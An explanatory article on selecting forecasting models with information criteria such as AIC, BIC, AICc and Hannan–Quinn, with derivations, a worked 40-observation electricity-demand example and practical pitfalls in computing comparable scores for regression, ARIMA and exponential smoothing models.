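# Choosing forecasting models with information criteria when many factors influence the series

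## What an information criterion is and what it is for

An information criterion is a score for a fitted statistical model. It adds a measure of how poorly the model fits the data to a penalty that grows with the number of parameters, which are the quantities the forecaster has to estimate, such as an intercept, a slope or a variance. To choose among several models of the same data, called the candidate set, a forecaster computes the score for each and takes the model with the lowest. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) comes from Hirotugu Akaike's *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification* (1974), and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes from Gideon Schwarz's *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978).

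Forecasters need such a score because adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to past data but can worsen its forecasts. One remedy is to fit each model to earlier data and measure its errors on later data, but this leaves fewer observations for fitting, which is a problem when the series is short. With an information criterion, the forecaster can fit each model to the whole series. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, found that AIC worked slightly better on average than validation on withheld data for choosing among the common exponential smoothing methods, which forecast from weighted averages of past values.

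### Trend, season and drivers

Some series can be forecast mostly from their own history. A forecaster can project a winter peak in demand, for example, without knowing what causes it. A model with a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern also needs few parameters. For quarterly data, a straight-line trend takes an intercept and a slope, the seasonal pattern takes three more parameters (with the fourth quarter as the baseline), and the error variance is the sixth.

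Electricity demand has a trend and a season too, but a hot week or a rise in prices can move it away from both. A driver is a variable other than the series' own past that might help to forecast it, and electricity demand has many. Hyndman and Fan (2008), in *Density forecasting for long-term peak electricity demand*, related demand to temperatures, calendar effects and some demographic and economic variables. Forecasters had used their method for South Australia since 2007. The list of drivers has since grown, and the *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology Information Paper* (2019) from AEMO, the Australian market operator, covers retail prices, heating and cooling degree days (a measure of how cold or hot the weather is), rooftop solar panels, energy storage, electric vehicles and the uptake of electric appliances.

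Including the right driver can greatly improve a forecast. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* uses a product's monthly sales from January 2005 to August 2021 and forecasts each of the last twelve months one month ahead. Exponential smoothing, which used only past sales, had a mean absolute error of 4,810. A regression on the same month's advertising spending reduced the error to 1,954. Adding eleven parameters to let sales differ by calendar month raised it to 2,590, an increase of about a third, although the extra parameters cannot have worsened the fit to the past data. One series and one test year are little evidence about advertising in general, but the example illustrates the two mistakes that matter here, which are omitting the most important driver and estimating too many parameters.

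### Fit and overfitting

A residual is the gap between an observation and the fitted model's value for it. Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals (SSE). Adding a driver cannot raise SSE, because least squares can always give it a coefficient of zero. In practice a nonzero coefficient nearly always lowers SSE slightly, because even an irrelevant driver correlates by chance with some of the noise in the data. A regression with as many free coefficients as observations can usually pass through every point, which brings SSE to zero.

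Overfitting means fitting those accidents as though they would recur. Suppose a regression with m coefficients leaves out nothing important and is fitted to 40 observations whose unpredictable part has variance 1. On average, its mean squared residual is 1 − m/40, while its mean squared error on new observations at the same driver values is 1 + m/40. With five coefficients the two figures are 0.875 and 1.125, and with twenty they are 0.50 and 1.50. Each additional coefficient therefore lowers the average error on the fitted data by 1/40 and raises the average forecast error by the same amount.

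*Causal models and predictors* points out that adding one driver changes the estimated effects of all the others, and that a spurious driver makes them noisier. Including a very weak seasonal pattern has the same effect.

An exception can occur when parameters outnumber observations. In a small polynomial example from *Double Descent* (2024), prediction error jumped for the cubic curve, which passed through all the data, then dropped sharply for the quartic, which was the correct model but had more terms than observations. AIC and BIC are meant for the more ordinary case, with fewer parameters than observations and preferably far fewer.

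### Two sources of forecast error

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard decomposition of the expected squared error of a forecast:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of the forecast error that would remain even with the correct model and perfect estimates. Bias comes from a misspecified model, one that cannot match the process behind the data whatever values its parameters take. For example, a model of demand may leave out temperature when temperature affects demand. Estimation variance comes from having only a sample. A different forty quarters would have given different coefficients, and so different forecasts. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that estimation variance grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

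The forecaster can therefore judge a driver by whether it removes more bias than it adds variance. Suppose again that the noise has variance 1, and that a driver, unrelated to the others, shifts the series by b whenever it moves by one standard deviation. Leaving the driver out adds b² to the expected squared error, while including it adds about 1/n because one more coefficient has to be estimated. With 40 observations, including the driver improves the forecast only if b is larger than about 0.16 in either direction; with 400 observations, 0.05 is enough. A forecaster with ten years of quarterly data therefore does better without a driver whose b is 0.1, even though its effect is real.

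This is why, as Shmueli says, the "wrong" model sometimes predicts better than the correct one. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants to reduce the combined error from bias and variance, and so may accept a less realistic model if its estimates are steadier. *Forecasting* reports an argument by Brighton and Gigerenzer that people worry too much about bias and too little about variance, and so favour methods that are too complex.

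We can't calculate any of this directly from the data, because b and the noise variance are unknown. An information criterion is a rule we can apply using only the fitted models.

### The log-likelihood

To compare models of different kinds, a forecaster needs a measure of fit that applies to all of them. A statistical model gives a probability distribution for each observation. The likelihood is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, that the model gives to the observed data. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, turns a product of many small numbers into a sum with one term per observation. A higher log-likelihood means a closer fit. All logarithms here are natural.

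If a model forecasts demand with a normal distribution of variance 1, an observation at the centre has density 0.399 and contributes −0.92 to the log-likelihood. An observation two units away has density 0.054 and contributes −2.92. Missing by two units therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 2 compared with a perfect forecast, and missing by four would lower it by 8.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that maximize this sum. It fails as a way of choosing between models for the reason already given for SSE. Schwarz observed that it "invariably" leads to choosing the model with the most parameters.

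### AIC and BIC

Both criteria start from the maximised log-likelihood, multiply it by −2 so that lower is better, and add a penalty. With k parameters and n observations:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k log n

*What is in the model?* (2025) gives them in this form, as do most current texts. Schwarz instead maximises the log-likelihood minus half of k log n, and gives Akaike's rule as maximising the log-likelihood minus k. Multiplying these expressions by −2 produces the formulas above. Some writers multiply by 2 instead, in which case the model with the highest score is chosen.

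AIC and BIC differ only in their penalty for each parameter. AIC's penalty is 2, however long the series. BIC's is log n, which is 3.7 for 40 observations and 6.9 for 1,000. With 8 or more observations, BIC's penalty is larger, so it never selects a larger model than AIC does. The penalties differ because the criteria have different aims. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same process, while BIC approximates a comparison of how probable the models are. Both remain standard tools, and *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) describes BIC as arguably the most widely used criterion.

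For regressions with normal errors of constant variance there is a shortcut, which Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, derives. The best estimate of the error variance is SSE/n. Putting it into the normal log-likelihood gives

−2 × log-likelihood = n log(SSE/n) + n log(2π) + n

The last two terms are the same for every model of the same n observations, so they cannot affect the ranking and forecasters often drop them. That leaves

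AIC = n log(SSE/n) + 2k

BIC = n log(SSE/n) + k log n

Here k includes the error variance as well as the intercept and the other coefficients. Because of the logarithm, the change in the first term depends on the proportion by which a driver reduces the residual variance. With 40 observations, a 1% reduction lowers that term by about 0.4, whether the forecaster measures demand in megawatts or gigawatts.

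### An example with 40 observations

Suppose a forecaster has ten years of quarterly electricity demand data, so n = 40. The first model has a trend and a seasonal pattern, with the six parameters counted earlier, and its residual variance SSE/n is 1.00 in suitable units. The second model adds three drivers, such as temperature, price and household income, so it has nine parameters, and its residual variance is 0.84.

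| | Trend and season | Trend, season and three drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, k | 6 | 9 |
| Residual variance, SSE/n | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| n log(SSE/n) | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| AIC penalty, 2k | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| **AIC** | **12.0** | **11.0** |
| BIC penalty, k log n | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| **BIC** | **22.1** | **26.2** |

Adding the drivers improves the fit by 7.0 points but requires three extra parameters. The AIC penalty for those parameters is 6, so the larger model scores better by one point. The BIC penalty is 11.1, so the smaller model scores better by about four.

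It helps to see how far the residual variance would have had to fall. The larger model wins on AIC if its residual variance is below 0.86, and on BIC only if it is below 0.76. Three drivers with no connection to demand at all would, on average, have brought it down to about 0.91 by chance. The observed 0.84 is better than that, though not by so much that luck is out of the question, and the two criteria draw the line on either side of it. (AICc, a version of AIC with an extra penalty for short series, also favours the smaller model here, by 14.5 to 17.0.)

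Real series produce the same split. Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu (2026), in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, study 154 years of data on the liver quality of Atlantic cod, which may depend on sea temperature, fish length, mortality and food supply. Before including any of these factors, they fitted autoregressive models, which forecast a value from the ones before it. With the signs turned so that lower is better, AIC was 363.7 for the model using one past year and 363.5 for the model using two, practically a tie. BIC was lower for the one-year model, at 372.9 compared with 375.6. Both criteria were much worse for the simplest model, which uses no past values, with an AIC of 495.5 and a BIC of 501.6.

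### The best of a bad set

Only differences in AIC between models of the same data are meaningful. If the forecaster had kept the constant terms in the 40-observation example, the scores would have been 125.5 and 124.5 instead of 12.0 and 11.0, but the gap would have been the same and the same model would still have had the lower score. *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013), a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, says that comparing AIC values across data sets is "essentially meaningless" and that AIC is not a measure of forecast accuracy.

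The model with the lowest score may therefore still be poor, if all the others are poorer. The textbook section *Selecting predictors* fits all 16 regressions that four drivers (income, industrial production, savings and unemployment) allow for US consumption. The model with all four has the lowest AIC, −409. A forecaster who never thought of savings would have only eight of these regressions to compare. The best of the eight uses the other three drivers and has an AIC of −243, well below the −155 of the model with no drivers, and the forecaster could not tell from these scores that a driver was missing. Yet when each observation in turn is left out and predicted from the rest, this model's mean squared error is 0.278, against 0.116 for the model with all four drivers.

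## Where the penalties of AIC and BIC come from

AIC is designed for predicting new data, which leads to its penalty of 2 per parameter. BIC's penalty is log n per parameter because it is designed for finding the most probable model. Both derivations rely on approximations, and several other criteria come from replacing one of those approximations.

### Final prediction error

Akaike's earlier criterion, the final prediction error (FPE) of 1969, dealt only with squared error. From the discussion of overfitting, the average squared error of a regression with m coefficients is proportional to 1 − m/n on the fitted data and to 1 + m/n on new observations. Multiplying the mean squared residual by the ratio of the two gives an estimate of the error on new data:

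FPE = (SSE/n) × (n + m)/(n − m)

In the 40-observation example, the model with only trend and season has five coefficients, and the model with three drivers has eight. These counts exclude the error variance, which is a parameter but not a coefficient. The models' FPEs are 1.00 × 45/35 = 1.29 and 0.84 × 48/32 = 1.26, so the larger model has a slightly lower FPE, and it also has the lower AIC. The two criteria usually select the same model because n log(FPE) is close to n log(SSE/n) + 2m when m is small relative to n, which is AIC apart from a constant.

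Akaike designed FPE for autoregressive models forecasting one step ahead. To compare models of any kind, he needed a measure of error for a whole probability distribution.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Let g be the true probability density of the data and f the density that a model gives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL = E[log g(y) − log f(y)]

where E is the average over all the data sets y that the true process could produce. The divergence is zero if f and g are the same and positive otherwise. If demand is normal with variance 1, for example, and a model has the right variance but a mean that is half a unit too high, the divergence is 0.125 per observation. Over 40 independent observations it adds up to 5, so the model's log-likelihood is on average 5 below that of the true density.

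Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, point out that the divergence behaves like a distance but is not strictly one. For instance, it is not symmetric. It is larger for overconfident forecasts than for vague ones: a normal model has a divergence of 0.81 per observation if its standard deviation is half the true value, but 0.32 if it is twice the true value.

Nobody can calculate the divergence for a real series, because g is unknown. But the term E[log g(y)] is the same for every model, so a forecaster can drop it and rank the models by E[log f(y)], the log-likelihood they would achieve on average with new data. Burnham and Anderson (2004) explain in *Multimodel Inference* that only differences in AIC are meaningful, because this unknown constant cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from another.

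### Deriving AIC

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to data y, obtaining parameter estimates θ̂, and then tests it on new data z of the same length from the same process. The forecaster wants to know the average of −2 log f(z | θ̂) but has only −2 log f(y | θ̂), which is too low on average because θ̂ was estimated from y. Cavanaugh and Neath give a derivation that finds the size of this gap by comparing each quantity with its value at the true parameter values θ₀.

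1. On the old data, the estimates fit better than the true values, because the forecaster chose them to maximise the likelihood. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, so the improvement in −2 log-likelihood is about (θ̂ − θ₀)² times the curvature of the log-likelihood. In a large sample, the variance of each estimate is about 1 divided by that curvature, so each parameter contributes 1 on average. The total is k. (With correlated estimates the argument uses matrices, and the total is still k.)
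2. The true values do equally well, on average, on the old data and the new.
3. On the new data, the estimates do worse than the true values. The same quadratic approximation applies, and the loss is again k on average.

Adding the gain on the old data to the loss on the new data gives

E[−2 log f(z | θ̂)] ≈ E[−2 log f(y | θ̂)] + 2k

and AIC is the observed −2 log f(y | θ̂) plus 2k. Without the factor of −2, the maximised log-likelihood overstates performance on new data by about k. Burnham and Anderson stress that this correction is "in no way arbitrary", and say that Akaike multiplied by −2 only for "historical reasons".

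The result is exact when the only parameter is the mean of n normal observations with a known variance of 1. In that case, −2 log-likelihood is the sum of squared deviations plus a constant. The sum of squared deviations around the true mean averages n for both the old and the new data. Around the sample mean, it averages n − 1 for the old data and n + 1 for the new. The difference is 2, which equals 2k because k is 1.

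The result depends on four assumptions:

- **A large sample.** Both the quadratic approximation and the variance of the estimates need large n. Cavanaugh and Neath warn that when k is around half of n, the true gap is often much larger than 2k.
- **Regular parameters.** Each true value must lie inside the permitted range, not on its edge, and the data must be able to determine it. Some models with interactions or hidden regimes fail this condition.
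- **A correct model.** The model must be able to match the true process, though it may include unnecessary parameters as well.
- **A fixed candidate set.** The averages are for a model chosen before seeing the data. The lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by luck.

Zhang, Yang and Ding add in *Information criteria for model selection* that even an accurate estimate of each model's error does not guarantee the best choice. If two models are both correct and one has an extra, useless parameter, chance still affects the difference between their scores, however long the series is.

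### When the model is wrong

The assumption of a correct model is hard to believe for a series with many drivers. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, drops it. Its penalty is

2 × trace(J V⁻¹)

where V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, and J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. Both are k-by-k matrices, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model is correct, J equals V, the trace is k, and the penalty is the same as AIC's.

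The two penalties can differ widely. Suppose temperature is normally distributed and the errors in a demand regression have a standard deviation proportional to how far temperature is from its average, but the regression assumes constant variance. The temperature coefficient then adds 3 to the trace instead of 1, so its penalty should be 6. AIC's penalty is only 2 because it doesn't account for how much one very hot quarter can move the estimate.

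A practical drawback of TIC is that the forecaster must estimate both matrices from the data. With nine parameters, each matrix has 45 distinct entries, and the example series has only 40 observations. Burnham and Anderson say that TIC needs quite large samples, and that the trace is often close to k anyway. Cavanaugh and Neath defend AIC by arguing that a model that leaves out something important usually fits so much worse that an inaccurate penalty does not change the ranking. That is a good reason to trust AIC to reject a plainly inadequate model, but it is less reassuring in the temperature example, where a model may fit fairly well and still have the wrong penalty.

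### AICc and the 40-observation example

AICc corrects for a small sample. In a regression with normal errors, the gap between old and new data has an exact formula, provided the model is correct, so the large-sample approximation is unnecessary. The main thing that approximation misses is the error in the estimated variance. With eight coefficients and 40 observations, SSE/n is on average only 80% of the true variance. The model's forecast distributions are then too narrow, which is the more expensive direction in which to be wrong. The exact penalty is

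2k × n/(n − k − 1)

Most texts write the same thing as AIC plus 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

In the example, this multiplies AIC's penalty by 40/33 for the model with six parameters and by 40/30 for the model with nine.

| | Trend and season | Trend, season and three drivers |
|---|---|---|
| n log(SSE/n) | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| AIC penalty | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| **AIC** | **12.0** | **11.0** |
| AICc penalty | 14.5 | 24.0 |
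| **AICc** | **14.5** | **17.0** |

The correction reverses AIC's choice, and the smaller model has the lower AICc by 2.5. The larger model would have needed a residual variance below 0.79 to have the lower AICc, compared with a threshold of 0.86 under AIC.

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless n is more than about 40 times the number of parameters in the largest model. For nine parameters that means about 360 observations, or 90 years of quarterly data, so by this rule most forecasters with quarterly or annual series should use AICc. Burnham and Anderson add that people often blame AIC for overfitting when the mistake was failing to use AICc.

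AICc applies to fewer types of model than AIC because its formula depends on the type of model. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai derived it for regressions and autoregressive models in 1989, and others have since extended it to other types. It still assumes that the model is correct. For regressions, it also treats the drivers' values as fixed, so drivers that vary randomly need a different correction.

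### Deriving BIC

BIC starts from the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all the values the parameters might take. The weights in this average come from a prior distribution π(θ), which describes how plausible each value is before anyone sees the data:

p(y | model) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

If all the candidate models are equally probable before seeing the data, Bayes' rule implies that the model with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable afterwards. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A larger model has a higher peak likelihood, but its prior also covers more parameter values that fit badly, which lower the average. The marginal likelihood therefore already includes a penalty for size, and the Laplace approximation makes this penalty explicit. Zhang and colleagues outline the steps.

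1. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, so the likelihood itself has the shape of a normal curve centred on the estimates θ̂.
2. With a large sample the peak is narrow and the prior hardly changes across it, so π(θ̂) can stand in for π(θ).
3. The volume under a normal curve in k dimensions is its height times (2π)^(k/2), divided by the square root of the determinant of its curvature matrix.
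4. Each observation adds about the same amount of curvature, so the matrix is about n times a fixed matrix B₀. Its determinant is then nᵏ times the determinant of B₀.

Taking logarithms gives

log p(y | model) ≈ log f(y | θ̂) − (k/2) log n + [log π(θ̂) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det B₀]

The terms in square brackets do not grow with n. Schwarz drops them, and multiplying the rest by −2 gives BIC. The log n appears because the width of the peak in each direction shrinks as 1/√n, so a shrinking share of the prior lies where the fit is good.

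Dropping those terms amounts to choosing a particular prior. CBMS (2012), a lecture series on model uncertainty, credits Adrian Raftery with pointing out that they cancel exactly for a unit information prior, which is a normal prior that is centred on the estimates and contains as much information as one observation. For a mean estimated from 100 observations with noise of variance 1, this prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty is log 100, or 4.6. A forecaster who considered every value from −5 to 5 equally plausible would need a penalty of 7.4. Widening that range to −50 to 50 would raise the penalty to 12.0.

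More data would not close these gaps. Schwarz proved that the error from dropping the terms stays bounded as n grows, but he did not prove that it disappears. Kass and Raftery (1995) therefore describe BIC as a rough approximation to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. A difference of one or two points in BIC could easily change sign under another reasonable prior.

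BIC's derivation, like AIC's, needs a large sample, regular parameters and a candidate set fixed in advance. The Laplace approximation does not require a correct model, but reading the result as the probability that a model is true requires one of the candidates to be true. This is because a Bayesian gives any model outside the set a probability of zero, as Geyer (2023) points out in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*.

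Step 4 can also fail for a time series. Schwarz's proof assumes independent observations that all carry the same kind of information. However, the information about the slope of a time trend grows roughly as n³, because later observations lie further from the middle of the series. If a heatwave indicator applies in only 4 of 40 quarters, the data contain only about four observations' worth of information on its effect. BIC's penalty is log 40 for each. In the 40-observation example, the trend's penalty does not affect the comparison because both models include the trend.

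Geyer converts BIC to probabilities by giving each model the weight exp(−BIC/2). If both models in the example start out equally probable, their scores of 22.1 and 26.2 give the smaller model a probability of about 89% and the larger one about 11%. Burnham and Anderson show that AIC fits the same scheme if the starting probabilities are unequal and depend on n and k. In the example, a Bayesian would reproduce AIC's preference by starting with odds of nearly 13 to 1 in favour of the model with the three drivers. Burnham and Anderson conclude that the choice between AIC and BIC cannot rest on whether one accepts Bayesian statistics.

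### Hannan–Quinn

The Hannan–Quinn criterion has a penalty between the other two for all but very short series:

HQ = −2 × log-likelihood + 2ck log(log n)

Here c is a constant greater than 1, although software commonly sets it to 1. Hannan and Quinn (1979) devised the criterion for choosing how many past values to include in an autoregression. Adding one more past value lowers n log(SSE/n) by about n times the squared correlation between the series and that past value, after allowing for the values in between. If the extra value is useless, the true correlation is zero, but the estimate still fluctuates. By the law of the iterated logarithm, n times the squared estimate goes no higher than about 2 log(log n) in the long run. A penalty just above this limit eventually excludes every useless past value, which makes the criterion consistent. Because the penalty grows so slowly, the criterion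 is less prone to including too few past values than other consistent criteria.

With c = 1, the penalty per parameter is 2.6 for 40 observations and 5.3 for a million. Doubling c to 2 has almost the same effect as that increase in data, so in practice the choice of constant matters more than the rate of growth. In the example, the smaller model scores 15.7 and the larger scores 16.5, which slightly favors leaving out the drivers.

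### What the penalties require as evidence

An extra parameter improves the score only if it lowers −2 log-likelihood by more than its penalty. If the parameter is useless and the sample is large, the reduction follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Each penalty therefore corresponds to a significance level, the probability that a useless parameter improves the score.

| Observations | AIC | Hannan–Quinn (c = 1) | BIC |
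|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.7% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 15.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 15.7% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

In a regression, the reduction is close to the square of the driver's t-statistic, which is its coefficient divided by the standard error. AIC therefore keeps a driver if the absolute value of its t-statistic is above about 1.4. With 100 observations, the threshold for BIC is about 2.1.

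A 15.7% level suits forecasting, though it is less strict than the conventional 5%. With a noise variance of 1, a driver with effect b is worth including if b² is more than 1/n. Including it reduces −2 log-likelihood by about 1 + nb² on average, where the 1 is the reduction that chance alone would produce. At the break-even point, nb² equals 1, so the average reduction is 2, which is AIC's penalty. A 5% test requires a reduction of 3.8, so it will often discard drivers that would have improved the forecast.

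The chi-square figures are too low for short series. If a forecaster adds one useless driver to the trend-and-season model with 40 observations, the exact probability that AIC selects it is about 20%, not the 15.7% given by the chi-square approximation. For AICc, the exact probability is about 12%. By the same small-sample calculation, the three drivers in the example would reduce the residual variance from 1.00 to 0.84 or lower about 13% of the time even if they had no connection with demand.

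## Computing the scores so that they can be compared

Two scores can differ because one model is better, or because the forecaster calculated them differently. In the 40-observation example, the gap in AIC was only one point, and many common mistakes shift a score by more than that. To avoid them, a forecaster can work in this order:

1. Fit every model to the same observations.
2. Use the same version of the series throughout, with the same transformation and the same differencing.
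3. Calculate the same kind of likelihood for every model, and count every estimated parameter, including the error variance.
4. Take the model with the lowest score and check its residuals for leftover autocorrelation.

### The same observations

With 40 quarters of data, a regression of demand on its previous four values uses 36 observations, because it cannot start until the fifth quarter. A regression on one previous value uses 39. Software often fits each model to as many observations as it can, so the log-likelihoods are sums of different numbers of terms.

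With normal errors of variance σ², each observation adds about log(2π) + 1 + log σ² to −2 log-likelihood, or 2.84 if σ² is 1. Adding a lag (past value) removes an observation, which then lowers −2 log-likelihood by 2.84. This is more than AIC's penalty of 2, so AIC tends to fall with every added lag, useful or not. In a unit ten times as large, σ² becomes 0.01, and losing an observation raises −2 log-likelihood by 1.77 instead. The number of lags with the lowest AIC can therefore depend on the unit of measurement.

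The remedy is to decide on the longest lag first and fit every candidate to the observations that the model with that lag can use, which here are the last 36. After choosing a model, the forecaster can refit it to all the data it can use. Lagged drivers and drivers with missing values also shorten the sample.

In the simulations in Ng and Perron's *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models* (2005), the number of autoregressive lags with the lowest AIC or BIC was sensitive to whether models with different lag lengths used the same number of observations, to how the penalty depended on the sample size, and to whether the variance estimate was adjusted for degrees of freedom.

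A variance estimate that allows for degrees of freedom divides SSE by n minus the number of coefficients, instead of by n. Using it adds roughly 1 to the penalty for each coefficient. In the 40-observation example, it raises AIC from 12.0 to 17.3 for the model with only trend and season, and from 11.0 to 20.0 for the model with three drivers, so the smaller model then has the lower score.

### The same transformation

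Forecasters often model the logarithm of a series when its fluctuations grow with its level. The AIC of a model for log y is on a different scale from the AIC of a model for y, because a probability density depends on the units. When demand is near 100, a range of one unit corresponds to a range of only 0.01 in log demand. The same probability is spread over a range a hundredth as wide, so the density is a hundred times as high. To express the score in terms of y, the forecaster adds a correction for every observation:

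AIC for y = AIC for log y + 2 × (sum of log yₜ over all observations)

The same correction applies to AICc and BIC.

Suppose that 40 quarters of demand have a geometric mean of 100. A model of demand has a residual variance of 25, and a model of log demand with the same number of parameters has a residual variance of 0.0027. Their values of n log(SSE/n) are 128.8 and −236.6. The correction for the log transformation adds 2 × 40 × log 100, or 368.4, to the log model's value, which brings it to 131.8. The log model is therefore worse by 3 points, although it would appear better by 365 points without the correction.

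No correction is needed if every candidate uses the log. George (2025), in *Time Series Linear Models*, compares six seasonal patterns for the log of Australian café and restaurant turnover. Their AICc values range from −1,085 to −1,234 and can be compared directly.

The likelihood for exponential smoothing includes a similar correction. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) uses this likelihood to compare models whose errors have a constant size with models whose errors are proportional to the level. AIC can distinguish the two types even when they have the same parameter values, and therefore the same point forecasts and mean squared error.

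### Differencing comes first

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Forecasters use it for series with a unit root, meaning that a shock shifts the level permanently, as in a random walk. An ARIMA model combines differencing with past values and past errors. ARIMA(2,1,2), for example, uses two past values, one round of differencing and two past errors.

AIC is not a valid way to choose the amount of differencing, even when it is used to choose everything else in the model. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that the likelihood of a differenced model covers only the differenced data, so its AIC is not comparable with that of an undifferenced model. For example, a series might be either a random walk or an autoregression that keeps 95% of its distance from the mean each quarter. The autoregression's likelihood includes the first observation, which may lie far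 from the mean. If the errors have variance 1, this adds about 5.2 to −2 log-likelihood. The random walk's likelihood has no such term because it covers only the changes.

Some software gives the first values a very large variance. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, choosing the number of differences by AIC then tends to difference the series too much. Unnecessary differencing can make forecasts less accurate. If a series is pure noise with variance 1 around a fixed mean, forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of 1, while forecasting no change from the last value gives 2. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore prefer as few differences as possible, though they note that Hendry (1997) takes a contrary view.

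They use the KPSS unit-root test to choose the amount of differencing before calculating any scores. Its null hypothesis is that the series has no unit root. If the test rejects this, the forecaster differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first result that is not significant. With the Dickey–Fuller test, which has the opposite null hypothesis, weak evidence leads to more differencing. Once all the remaining candidates have the same differencing, AICc can rank them.

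### The same likelihood and a full count

Hyndman fits the same regression to 100 simulated observations with two R functions. One gives an AIC of 275.6 and the other −8.2, because only the first includes the constant n log(2π) + n. If a forecaster scored one model with the first function and a rival model with the second, this constant would distort the comparison.

ARIMA software may also replace the exact likelihood with a faster approximation that treats the first few observations as given. The Hyndsight post warns against comparing scores computed this way, because different models may treat different observations as given. It adds that AIC makes little sense if the forecaster fitted the model by a method other than maximum likelihood, such as minimising the mean absolute percentage error. The derivation of the 2k penalty relies on estimates that maximise the likelihood.

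Omitting the error variance from every parameter count does not affect comparisons by AIC or BIC, because all the scores fall by the same amount. Omitting it from only one model's count lowers that model's AIC by 2, which is twice the AIC gap in the 40-observation example. Even a consistent omission can affect comparisons by AICc, because the AICc penalty is not proportional to k. In the example, it narrows the AICc gap from 2.5 points to 1.9.

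Which parameters to count is less obvious in exponential smoothing, where the forecaster also estimates the starting level, trend and seasonal pattern. Snyder and Ord call it a puzzle whether the penalty should include these starting values, and examine arguments on both sides. Hyndman and Khandakar include them. For monthly data, a seasonal pattern then adds 12 parameters (one smoothing parameter and 11 free starting values), which raises the AIC penalty by 24. Without the starting values, the increase would be 2, so this decision can easily determine whether the chosen model is seasonal.

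### Checking the residuals

The usual regression likelihood treats the errors as independent. If they are autocorrelated, meaning related across time, a slowly changing driver can look more useful than it is. Suppose the errors and a useless driver both have a correlation of 0.8 from one quarter to the next, fading geometrically at longer lags. In a large sample, adding the driver lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 4.6 on average, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. Adding it therefore lowers AIC about half the time, instead of 16% of the time.

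A common check is the Ljung–Box test, which combines the residuals' autocorrelations at several lags into one statistic. The OTexts textbook section *ARIMA vs ETS* reports p-values of 0.9 and 0.6 for two models of quarterly cement production, so neither shows signs of leftover autocorrelation. A very small p-value would suggest that all the candidates may lack something, such as another lag, and that the forecaster should revise the set before trusting the ranking.

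For a regression with drivers, one remedy is to let the errors follow an ARIMA model. *Dynamic regression models* describes fitting such a model to every subset of drivers and choosing the one with the lowest AICc. If the errors need differencing, the software differences the series and all its drivers during estimation. The forecaster should use the same degree of differencing for every subset, because the scores may not be comparable if the software chooses it separately for each one.

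### How automatic routines search

Even after the differencing is settled, there are many ARIMA models to try. Hyndman and Khandakar allow up to five past values and five past errors, plus up to two of each from the same season in earlier years. That makes 324 combinations, before considering whether to include a constant. Their routine fits only some of them:

1. It fits four starting models, ranging from one with no past values or errors to one with two of each and a seasonal term of each kind.
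2. It takes the one with the lowest AIC and tries up to 17 small variations, such as adding or removing one past value, one past error or the constant.
3. Whenever a variation has a lower AIC, the routine moves to that model and tries variations of it.
4. It stops when no variation has a lower AIC.

The routine also rejects models that are numerically unstable or hard to fit. It can miss the model with the lowest score if every small change to the current model raises the score but a larger change would lower it.

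*Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2024) documents an R package that uses AICc by default and lets the user turn off the stepwise search. The package uses an approximate likelihood during the search if the series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period longer than 12. A forecaster can include drivers in the ARIMA model but has to choose them separately, because the search covers only the ARIMA terms and the constant.

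Exponential smoothing does not need this shortcut. By default, the same package considers two types of error, three of trend and three of seasonal pattern, which gives 18 combinations. It excludes some with infinite variance, fits the rest and selects the one with the lowest AICc.

A larger set of candidate models does not guarantee better forecasts. Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on the seasonal series of the M3 forecasting competition, while ARIMA did better on the annual series. They mention Hyndman's speculation that the larger number of ARIMA models harms forecasts by adding uncertainty.

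### Exponential smoothing against ARIMA

Forecasters can use AICc to choose the best exponential smoothing model and the best ARIMA model, but not to choose between the two. Hyndman and Khandakar fit both to 55 years of US electricity generation. The AIC is 634.0 for exponential smoothing and 578.7 for ARIMA, a gap that would be overwhelming evidence for ARIMA if both models came from the same family.

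Most of this gap arises because the exponential smoothing score leaves out constant terms that the ARIMA score includes. For 55 observations, these terms are 55 × (log 2π + 1 − log 55), or −64. Including them lowers the exponential smoothing score to about 570, which is below the ARIMA score.

This still does not make the comparison fair. The exponential smoothing likelihood covers all 55 values, given an estimated starting level and trend, while the ARIMA likelihood covers 54 changes. Hyndsight notes that the AIC values differ even for simple exponential smoothing and its equivalent ARIMA model.

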